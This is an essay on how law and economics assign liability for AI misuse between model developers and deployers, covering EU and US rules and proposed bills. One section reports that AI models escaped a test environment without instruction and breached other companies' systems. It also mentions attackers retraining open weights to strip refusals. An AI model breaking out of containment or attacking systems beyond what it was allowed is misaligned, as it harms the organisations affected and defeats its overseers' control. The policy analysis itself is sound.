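If the developer has to pay for everything, it buys the ransomware filter but not the property check, because paying $300,000 in damages is cheaper. The total cost is $2.3 million a year, and people looking for flats still lose money to fraud. If the deployers have to pay for everything, they spend $10.03 million. If each side handles the misuse it can prevent more cheaply, the total is $2.03 million.

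### When both sides have to act

The test assumes that one party can prevent the harm alone. In 1973 the economist John Prather Brown analysed accidents in which the risk depends on the care that both sides take. Schäfer and Schönenberger write the total cost in such cases as

c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y)

where x and y are the two sides' levels of care, c is the cost of that care, and d is the expected harm. Each side should add precautions until the last one costs as much as the harm it prevents, assuming that the other side does the same.

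Suppose criminals also reach the invented developer's model through stolen customer accounts. For $100,000 a year, the developer can spot them by comparing traffic across deployers, but only if the deployers attach a customer number to each request, which costs them $20,000 in total. Together the two measures prevent $900,000 of a $1 million loss, but neither prevents any of it alone. The deployers have the cheaper measure, but if only they act, they spend $20,000 and the whole loss remains. If both sides act, the total cost, including the remaining loss, falls to $220,000.

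It is hard to write a liability rule that gives both sides a reason to prevent harm. In the textbook case of an injurer and a victim, the victim has no financial reason to be careful if the injurer always pays in full. Dividing the loss in fixed shares weakens both sides' incentives. A company that bears half of the loss would not spend $600,000 to prevent $900,000 of harm, because it would save only $450,000.

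A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than the court requires, can do better. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that the rule also works when two parties cause the harm, which is closer to the case of a developer and a deployer who both fail to stop a criminal. If only one of them was careless, that party pays for all the harm, so both have reason to meet the standard. But the court has to set that standard correctly, which would be difficult for AI safeguards because nobody can yet calculate how much risk an extra filter removes.

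Negligence also leaves some harm unpaid for. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxi drivers who drive carefully but still hit a pedestrian now and then. Because careful drivers owe nothing, fares do not include the cost of these accidents, and people take too many taxis. Strict liability makes injurers pay even when they were careful, so fares include that cost. But if pedestrians can recover their losses whenever they have been careful, they have too little reason to limit how much they walk. Shavell proves that no rule that looks only at the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives for how much they drive or walk.

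That difficulty matters less when the victim can do little to prevent the harm. A woman whose photograph appears online cannot do much to stop a stranger from making a deepfake of it, so strict liability would not make her careless. It would also add the cost of the harm to the price of the service that makes such images. It would not settle which company behind that service should pay.

### The case for developers

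One argument for placing the burden on developers is that a developer can cover every product built on its hosted model with a single filter, so an attacker gains nothing by looking for the most careless deployer. In the invented example, one filter also costs a fifth as much as 200 separate ones.

The developer also knows more about the model. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A deployer who did this might not notice the change, whereas the developer has the original test results and the staff to repeat the tests.

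Large developers can pay damages that would bankrupt most of their customers. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for ways to prevent it, including ways no regulator has thought of.

Each of these arguments has limits. The developer's single filter has to suit every deployer's product, and the developer cannot foresee every change that deployers make to its models. Even a rich company could not pay for the damage from a deadly epidemic.

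A developer who pays for all misuse may become too cautious, because it collects only part of the benefit from legitimate use. Williams and colleagues warn that such a developer might forbid customers from modifying its models, or store their conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring use. Deployers would also have less reason to be careful if the developer always paid.

A developer's terms of service can complicate the matter further by requiring deployers to reimburse it for any damages. Two large companies might use such a clause to assign a task to whichever can do it more cheaply. But a small deployer that accepts the same clause may be unable to pay, so the clause would do little to protect the developer.

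### The case for deployers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually cannot tell whether a request is misuse, because the harm depends on context it does not see. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are on a web page. Only the page is malicious, and the model never sees it. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary office emails too.

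They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are also ordinary biology questions. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. These requests don't require getting past the model's refusals, so better refusals would not help.

If harm depends on context, it seems to follow that the party that knows the context should carry the burden. A deployer that sells software to letting agents can ask for proof of ownership. In older industries, operators of dangerous products also have duties. Airlines run their own safety programmes even though other companies build the aircraft, and hospitals report faults in equipment they did not design.

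But the argument from context does not necessarily place the burden on deployers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against phishing with email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. The recipient's email provider usually runs these, and it may have no connection with the deployer or the developer. They also want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it, citing the least-cost avoider principle. And they think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from good uses.

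They also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them. A model cannot verify whether an adult in a requested nude image has consented, but refusing all such images harms society much less than refusing to write any emails. Where a blanket refusal does little harm, a safeguard in the model can work well even without context.

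Part of the essay is also out of date. In 2024 an attacker typically asked a model for one piece of text and did the rest. An AI agent that researches the victim, builds the fake web page and sends the email has most of the context that the earlier model lacked. The essay's judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws is also hard to maintain now that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write working attacks for most of the flaws in its developer's test.

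The comparison with airlines is also incomplete. Regulators certify an aircraft before any airline may fly it, so the airline's duties add to the manufacturer's.

### The case for sharing the duty

A third position places the burden on both, because each controls measures the other cannot apply. Only the developer can filter the original training data or compare traffic across deployers, and only the deployer can match a request against its own customer records. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the two traditions of safety work behind this division. Traditional safety engineers assess a system where people use it, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on frontier AI look for dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model that explains how to make a bomb.

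*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and it rejects blanket statements that exclude either. This fits the invented example, in which the cheapest arrangement made the developer responsible for the ransomware filter and a deployer responsible for the property check.

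Sharing the burden works badly if nobody knows who is supposed to do what. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone, such as a collision between two barges. If neither captain knows how costly turning would be for the other, neither can predict which of them a court will later call the least-cost avoider. A captain who turns also protects the other from liability. Each therefore has some reason to hope the other will act, and both take too little care.

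When either the developer or the deployer could install a filter, each may leave it to the other. A deployer may assume that the developer already screens for fraud, while the developer assumes that a company serving bank customers will do its own screening. They have time to agree on who will screen, but many developers publish too little about their safeguards for a deployer to check.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that fines can solve this problem. A regulator gives each party a specific task and fines it for failing, whether or not an accident follows, so neither gains by relying on the other. They describe this as ideal regulation and admit that companies may influence a real regulator. A regulator would also have to choose the right tasks, which is no easier than it would be for a court. The choice is simplest for measures that only one side can take.

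### Deployers who could never pay

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. Suppose a hypothetical deployer has $200,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance each year that someone uses its service to cause $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the owner can lose only what the company has, so the company's expected loss is $2,000. A $10,000 safeguard that halved the chance of harm would save other people about $250,000 a year but save the company only $1,000, so the owner would lose money by buying it.

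Schäfer and Schönenberger list other situations that weaken an injurer's incentive to take care, such as when the injurer stays anonymous or few victims sue. If only half of the victims sue, a court can restore the incentive by doubling the damages. Doubling does not help if the company cannot pay even the original amount.

Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer that expects to pay for harm can refuse to cover a deployer without safeguards. But the insurer must first estimate the risk, which is hard when misuse is rare. A regulator could also require safeguards directly and check for them before any harm occurs.

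The law could instead make the developer pay whatever a deployer cannot. The developer would then have a reason to vet its customers more closely than most of the companies in PIRG's sign-up test did. It might also turn away start-ups and volunteers because their small fees would not justify the risk.

### Open weights

A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so many possible duties on developers would be impractical for open models, as Williams and colleagues note. Liability can still influence the developer's decisions before release, such as how thoroughly to test the model, what to remove from the training data, and whether to publish the weights.

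Holding a developer liable for all the harm that follows from a release could stop useful releases. A developer that publishes free weights earns little from most downloads, while other people receive most of the benefit, so it might withhold a model that would do more good than harm. With no liability, however, it might publish a model whose harms outweigh its benefits.

A compromise would make the developer responsible for dangers that reasonable tests before release would have revealed. OpenAI ran such a test when it retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. The test shows what an attacker with similar skill could do with the weights, but not what someone might achieve two years later with better methods.

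After a developer releases a model's weights, a company that serves the model to the public can filter requests and close accounts but the developer cannot, so those duties have to fall on the company. The company may also be better placed to assess its own changes than one that modifies a hosted model from outside, because it can examine the weights directly. An attacker who runs the model alone will ignore any legal duty placed on deployers. The remaining defences against that attacker are whatever the developer did before release and the protections around possible victims, such as the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

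### How a weak rule can lower safety

Lawmakers might still be tempted to regulate only the businesses that put a model to a particular use, since that is where the harm occurs. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this could make products less safe. The players are a regulator, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for one use. They move in this order:

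1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings it to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises the safety level to β₁, or leaves it unchanged.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies divide as agreed.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and revenue rises with it. If δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, the two profits are

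Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of providing it. Because the cost depends on the square of the effort, each improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, and r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50.

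Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The generalist stops investing in safety because the specialist must meet the minimum anyway. The specialist has to provide all 0.49 units, and goes ahead because the cost still leaves it a tiny profit. The table applies the formulas to an equal split.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1.0 for the specialist |
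|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the generalist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

In the paper's own example, the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist ends up with 88 percent, the specialist makes no profit, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

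A slightly weaker rule would lower safety by much more than 0.01. With an equal split, the generalist prefers to do nothing whenever the specialist's minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety by about a quarter, to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They then add performance as a second quality and solve 49,686 versions of the game by computer. Safety again falls when the required minimum is just below the unregulated level and applies mainly to the specialist.

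The last column of the table shows why the generalist and the specialist might both welcome a stricter rule that covers them both. Without it, they could agree to add 0.5 units of safety each, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking the agreement. The generalist expects this and holds back too, so each adds only 0.25 units. The rule makes both promises credible, and both companies earn more.

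These results depend on strong assumptions. In the game, the regulator catches every violation, and the companies know each other's costs. The specialist can always make up for what the generalist leaves out, whereas a real deployer could not filter the training data of a finished model. The game's specialist also cannot make the model less safe, although people who retrain real models often do.

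The game assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, and this assumption matters most for misuse. Parents might pay more for a safer teddy bear, but someone who wants to make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph will not pay extra to protect the stranger. If customers paid nothing for safety, the companies in the one-quality game would provide none without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce safety. The danger that a weak rule will backfire is therefore greatest for products whose buyers already care about safety.

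### Regulating those who modify models

Williams and colleagues examine the choice regulators face when other people modify a developer's model. They consider both further training and software built around the model, such as a program that turns it into an agent. They don't study businesses that use a model unchanged, so their recommendations cover only some deployers.

Many downstream users modify AI models. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Further training usually costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, yet many modifications improve a model's test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would.

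Governments could handle modified AI models in three ways. Regulating those who modify a model lets a regulator act against someone who makes it dangerous, but it brings thousands of small businesses under rules that they may not have the money or information to follow. Regulating only the original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small but leaves gaps. For example, a developer could set up a subsidiary to train its model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use. Relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law is easy to introduce but may give careless companies too little reason to change.

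Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance that asks developers to tell their customers which changes are risky, and asks modifiers to report incidents and avoid undocumented models. Governments that regulate developers should also require them to consider how others are likely to modify their models. A developer could then leave a safety margin, so that a modest improvement does not make a model dangerous. For hosted models, it could limit how much further training a customer may do, or check the customer first.

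Direct rules for modifiers would follow only if harm continued. They would apply to anyone who changed an already regulated model and either deliberately weakened its safeguards or had another reason to think it had become unacceptably dangerous, such as a warning from the developer or a large improvement at a task useful for attacks. The modifier would have to register and either show that the model was still safe enough or add safeguards until it was.

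This sequence avoids the trap in the game because it begins with developers instead of placing a weak rule on specialists alone. But waiting for evidence of harm is risky. According to the paper, verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. If so, regulators could wait a long time for evidence while the harm was occurring, and for the most severe kinds of misuse, even the first clear case would come too late.

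### What happened when payment losses moved

Card payments offer some evidence of how businesses respond when a loss moves to them. In the United States, when a thief copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. On 1 October 2015, the main card networks changed this rule to encourage the use of chips, which are much harder to copy. Under the new rule, the loss fell on the shop's side if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe. If both had adopted chips, the issuing bank still paid.

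Chips in payment cards require care from both sides, because they stop counterfeit fraud only if the issuer puts one in the card and the shop can read it. The new rule charged the loss to whichever side had not supported the chip.

In Britain, the change concerned transfer fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Many banks had followed a voluntary code on repaying victims, with uneven results. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay most victims up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, so the recipient's bank also has a reason to look for criminals' accounts.

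The American figures below come from the Federal Reserve's study of payment fraud, and the British ones from the banking trade body UK Finance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US card fraud in person | $3.68 billion (2015) | $2.91 billion (2016) |
| US card fraud online or by phone | $3.40 billion (2015) | $4.57 billion (2016) |
| UK transfer fraud, losses | £459.7 million (2023) | £450.7 million (2024) |
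| UK transfer fraud, cases | 232,429 (2023) | 185,733 (2024) |

In-person card fraud in the United States fell by about a fifth in a year. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with working chip readers was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. But online and phone fraud, which the chip doesn't prevent, rose by more than in-person fraud fell, so total card fraud increased by about 6 percent.

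Thieves may have moved from shops to websites, much as an attacker moves to a deployer without filters, but online shopping was also growing quickly, which would have increased online fraud anyway. It is also unclear how much the new liability rule contributed to the improvement in shops, because some banks and retailers were already adopting chips after large thefts of card data, such as the one at Target in 2013. The rule probably sped up adoption, but the chips themselves stopped the counterfeits, and the 87 percent figure covers only shops that had installed chip readers.

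The card networks gave petrol stations until April 2021 to replace the card readers in their fuel pumps, because the work was expensive. The delay made sense for the stations, but it also left thieves a place to use copied cards.

The British rule helped victims get their money back. UK Finance reported that victims recovered 62 percent of their losses in 2023. The payments regulator put the figure at 86 percent for claims under the new rule in the rule's first three months, but that excludes losses the rule does not cover.

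The rule's effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. It applied for only the last twelve weeks of 2024, so it cannot directly explain most of that year's 20 percent drop in cases, though banks may have tightened their checks in advance because they knew they would soon have to pay. In the first full half-year under the rule, January to June 2025, cases fell 8 percent from a year earlier, but losses rose 12 percent. The fall in cases is some evidence against critics' fear that guaranteed repayment would make customers careless, but the larger average loss could mean that people took bigger risks or that criminals concentrated on richer victims.

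The British rule also requires no repayment from online platforms, though they might prevent some of the fraud with little effort. UK Finance estimates that about 70 percent of cases start online, often with a false advertisement or a message on a social network, and removing one advertisement could protect many banks' customers at once. A rule that divided the cost of AI misuse between deployers and their customers' banks would likewise leave out the developer.

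Every card payment and bank transfer also leaves a record of the amount and the institutions that handled it, which makes it possible to identify who has to pay under the rule. The victim of an AI-written scam or a deepfake, however, often can't show which model produced it, and a rule that moves the loss to a developer or deployer has no effect until someone identifies the model.

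## How law in 2026 divides the duty

The law can push a company to apply a safeguard by fining it for omitting it, or by making it compensate victims. A regulator can impose a fine before anyone is harmed, but the money goes to the state. Damages go to the victim, who first has to find someone to sue. Neither gives a careless company much reason to change unless that company has to pay, and the amount is large compared with the cost of the safeguard.

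As of early December 2026, the European Union (EU) and a few US states have binding rules on AI models. The US Congress has only proposals, the most detailed being the Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill. The table sorts the main rules by who carries the duty.

| Who carries the duty | Enacted law | Bills, drafts and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly developers | EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models; frontier-model laws in California and New York | AI LEAD Act; CLAIM Act; Great American AI Act |
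| Developers and the companies that build on or run their models | EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems; EU Product Liability Directive | AI Agent Accountability Act; TRUMP AMERICA AI Act |
| Users, with a shield for developers | None of those covered here | White House framework; RISE Act |

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It calls the developer of a model its provider. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. They also have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

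The duty to inform other companies addresses the lack of safety information that Chae and colleagues found in model cards. But models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption therefore covers many of the open-weight models whose deployers must add most of the protection themselves.

Duties to prevent misuse apply to the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, partly by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt.

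A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps providers show that they comply. It lists four risks providers should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The list does not include ordinary fraud or fake nudes.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that skips a required safeguard against a severe risk can therefore face a large fine, but none of the money goes to the victims.

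### Deployers and modifiers in the EU

The word "deployer" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in most writing on AI. A company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of an AI system. A deployer is an organisation that uses a finished system in its work. Someone who uses AI privately is neither a provider nor a deployer. Under the Act, FoloToy would be a provider, while a firm that bought software to sort job applications would be a deployer.

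Most of the duties on deployers concern high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse when it designs the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

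These rules do little about most misuse. The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, and a general chatbot is not intended for writing ransomware. A company that offers such a chatbot without a fraud filter mainly has to follow the transparency rules, such as by telling customers that they are talking to a machine. If criminals then use the chatbot for fraud, the Act does not make the company liable for the missing filter.

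Sexual images are an exception. The negotiators' agreement in May added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers systems that companies sell for this purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban comes closer than the Act's other rules to penalising companies for omitting a safeguard, although the penalty is again a fine.

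A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider must give the new provider information to help it, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out a high-risk use.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 calculations, the threshold would be 10^25. According to Williams and colleagues' figures, further training usually uses less than 1 percent as much computing power as the original. In this example, that would be under 3 × 10^23 calculations, or less than about a thirtieth of the threshold.

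The Commission expected few modifications to reach the computing-power threshold at first. The threshold protects thousands of small businesses from paperwork for minor adjustments, which was one of Williams and colleagues' concerns. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Removing a model's refusals, the change that matters most for misuse, takes far less computing power than the threshold.

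### Compensation in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a product is defective, its manufacturer has to compensate victims for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data, even if the manufacturer was careful. If the defect is in a component, the component's maker is liable too, so someone injured by a toy with a defective AI model could sue both the toymaker and the model's developer.

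A manufacturer does not owe the victim less when a criminal's act contributed to the harm. The victim still has to show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts have not yet decided what level of safety this requires of a model whose filters occasionally fail.

The directive can therefore make a company pay for physical injuries caused by leaving out a necessary safeguard, whether the company built the model or the finished product. Other losses from misuse fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, so a business that loses money to ransomware cannot. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude could claim for a diagnosed psychological illness but not for the damage to her reputation. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, which may cover some open-weight models.

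National courts also apply their own laws. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes in search results, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). Google had argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier places the case in an old dispute over whether an internet company is more like a telephone network, which is not responsible for what callers say, or a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints.

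The German case concerns false statements, not misuse. Google is both developer and deployer, so the court did not have to divide the loss between two companies. The defence it rejected resembles leaving confirmation depth to the recipient, since both rely on someone downstream to be careful. But a jeweller who does not wait long enough loses their own watch, whereas a reader who fails to check a false summary may harm the person it describes. The ruling puts the loss on the party that could have prevented the error. It does not establish that the same court would make a developer pay for a crime that someone committed with its model.

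### State and ordinary law in the United States

California and New York have enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the governor of Illinois would probably sign a similar bill soon, and that of the three, only the Illinois bill requires outside audits.

California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The largest developers have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so the penalty for a single violation that led to more than $1 billion in damage would be less than a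 thousandth of the loss.

The California law gives victims no right to compensation, so they have to rely on ordinary accident law. This works poorly for misuse because courts often treat a criminal's deliberate act as the real cause of the harm. A company that made the crime easier may therefore not be liable unless it should have foreseen the crime. In a submission to US senators, LawAI, a research institute, warned that existing law "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI".

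Courts have started to accept that an AI system can be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer over harm to a teenage user. If a criminal used an AI system to harm a third party, a victim suing the developer would also have to overcome the objection that the criminal caused the harm.

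### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act to settle such questions nationally. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) was introduced on 29 September 2025 and referred to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a victim could win against a developer that took too little care over the design, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. To prove careless design, the victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, so a victim could argue that the developer should have trained the model to refuse certain requests.

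The claim for a dangerous product matters most for misuse. It applies if the product is dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and the developer is liable even if it took every possible care. A developer therefore could not escape liability merely because the user was a criminal, but the victim would still have to show that the defect was a close enough cause of the harm.

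The bill covers financial loss, damaged reputations and mental anguish, so a woman depicted in a fake nude could claim for harm that the European directive leaves out. Individuals, groups of individuals and government attorneys may sue, but the bill does not list companies, even though its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". A company that loses money to ransomware might have to depend on an attorney general to take up its case.

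Deployers are liable only in certain situations. The bill defines "deployer" broadly enough to include someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes.

| Situation | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The deployer uses the system as its developer intended but adds no filter | The developer, if the victim proves one of the four claims |
| The deployer makes a substantial modification that causes the harm | The deployer, as if it were a developer |
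| The deployer intentionally misuses the system and causes the harm | The deployer, as if it were a developer |
| The developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts | The deployer, in the developer's place |
| Both contributed to the harm in ways the bill covers | Each for its own part |

The first situation is the most awkward for assigning the loss. The deployer in the earlier example saves $10,000 a year by leaving out a filter that would prevent $100,000 in harm. If the victim also sues a developer that can pay, the court has to dismiss the deployer from the case on request. The deployer keeps its $10,000, and the developer may have to pay for a gap it did not know about. This gives the developer a reason to require the filter by contract. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut off a deployer that refuses, but it can't do so if the deployer has a copy of the weights.

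The outcome might be different for a deployer that builds its own product. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and an application can be an AI system. A court could therefore treat FoloToy as the developer of its teddy bear and hold it liable for missing filters. A business that only licenses a finished chatbot would have more protection.

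The rule on modifications may also fail where it would be most useful. A change is substantial only if it alters the system's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Most of the open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined carry permissive licences, which authorise almost any change. OpenAI also stated in advance that attackers could retrain gpt-oss to get past its refusals. Someone who removes a model's refusals may therefore not have made a substantial modification. They would be liable if they misused the model themselves, but if they only shared the altered copy, the original developer might have to defend the claim.

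The rule that puts deployers in the developer's place would give deployers a reason to check whom they buy from, because a company that builds on a failing start-up's model would risk taking over the start-up's liability. The deployer could seek repayment from the developer, including its legal costs, but a developer that could not pay the victim probably could not repay the deployer either. The victim would get nothing under the rule if the deployer had no money. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make some of them easier to sue.

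The AI LEAD Act would also limit developers' contracts, making a clause unenforceable if it waives rights or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group with its own model bill, complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model. It is less clear whether the Act covers a clause that requires the deployer to reimburse the developer. Such a clause leaves the victim's claim intact, so a court might enforce it, and the deployer would then bear the loss.

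The bill does not list the safeguards a company needs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, presents this as leaving companies free to innovate. The omission also leaves judges to decide, after the harm, which precautions were reasonable. A victim does not need to identify a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", but as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, the bill does not define that phrase.

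### Bills about agents that act alone

The newer bills respond mainly to harm that AI agents cause without a criminal directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment with no direct human instruction and breached the AI company Hugging Face (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests.

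Nobody was using the models to attack those companies, so these incidents are not misuse. They revealed a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which requires proof of intent. A person who orders an agent to break into a bank has that intent. If an agent does it without such an order, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, with nobody responsible under existing law.

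Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. In early October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it.

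*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US senator's bill that would set different tests for the developer of an AI agent and for its operator, the person or company that runs it. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims. Operators would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

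The bill therefore sets a stricter standard for developers than for operators. A developer that carelessly skips a safeguard against hacking would bear some of the loss, but an operator that does the same might not, because it is liable only if it knew about the danger. This difference would have mattered little in the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI both developed and ran the models.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley said the bill would also make clear that hacking penalties apply to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The bill's test for developers could matter in the same cases. Moonshot, for example, knew that Kimi K3.1 Pro could hack because it had measured the ability. A court would have to decide whether removing cyber material from the training data was a reasonable precaution when most of that ability remained.

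Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on 7 October, goes further (Targeted News Service). Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. This matters because the victims of an AI agent often have no contract with its developer.

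Under the CLAIM Act, a developer could not skip a safeguard to save money and then defend itself by arguing that most of its competitors had skipped it too. But the draft concerns harm that agents cause, so if a criminal had directed the agent, the developer's liability would depend on how the final text treated the criminal's role. The operator might also have less reason to be careful if victims could always seek compensation from a richer developer.

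LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury. He also proposed letting consumers sue either company when an agent commits a cyberattack. These proposals would avoid the AI LEAD Act's automatic protection for many deployers, but a court would still have to divide the damages between the two companies.

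### Drafts of a single national rule

Several other drafts would replace some state laws with national ones. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It covers a deployer that skips a safeguard more directly than the other American proposals do. If the developer had also been careless, the deployer's share of the loss would depend on how courts divided responsibility.

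The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, places its safety duties on developers alone. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Those that didn't would face civil penalties and court orders. As in Europe, the law would punish developers for breaking their safety duties but would not compensate anyone.

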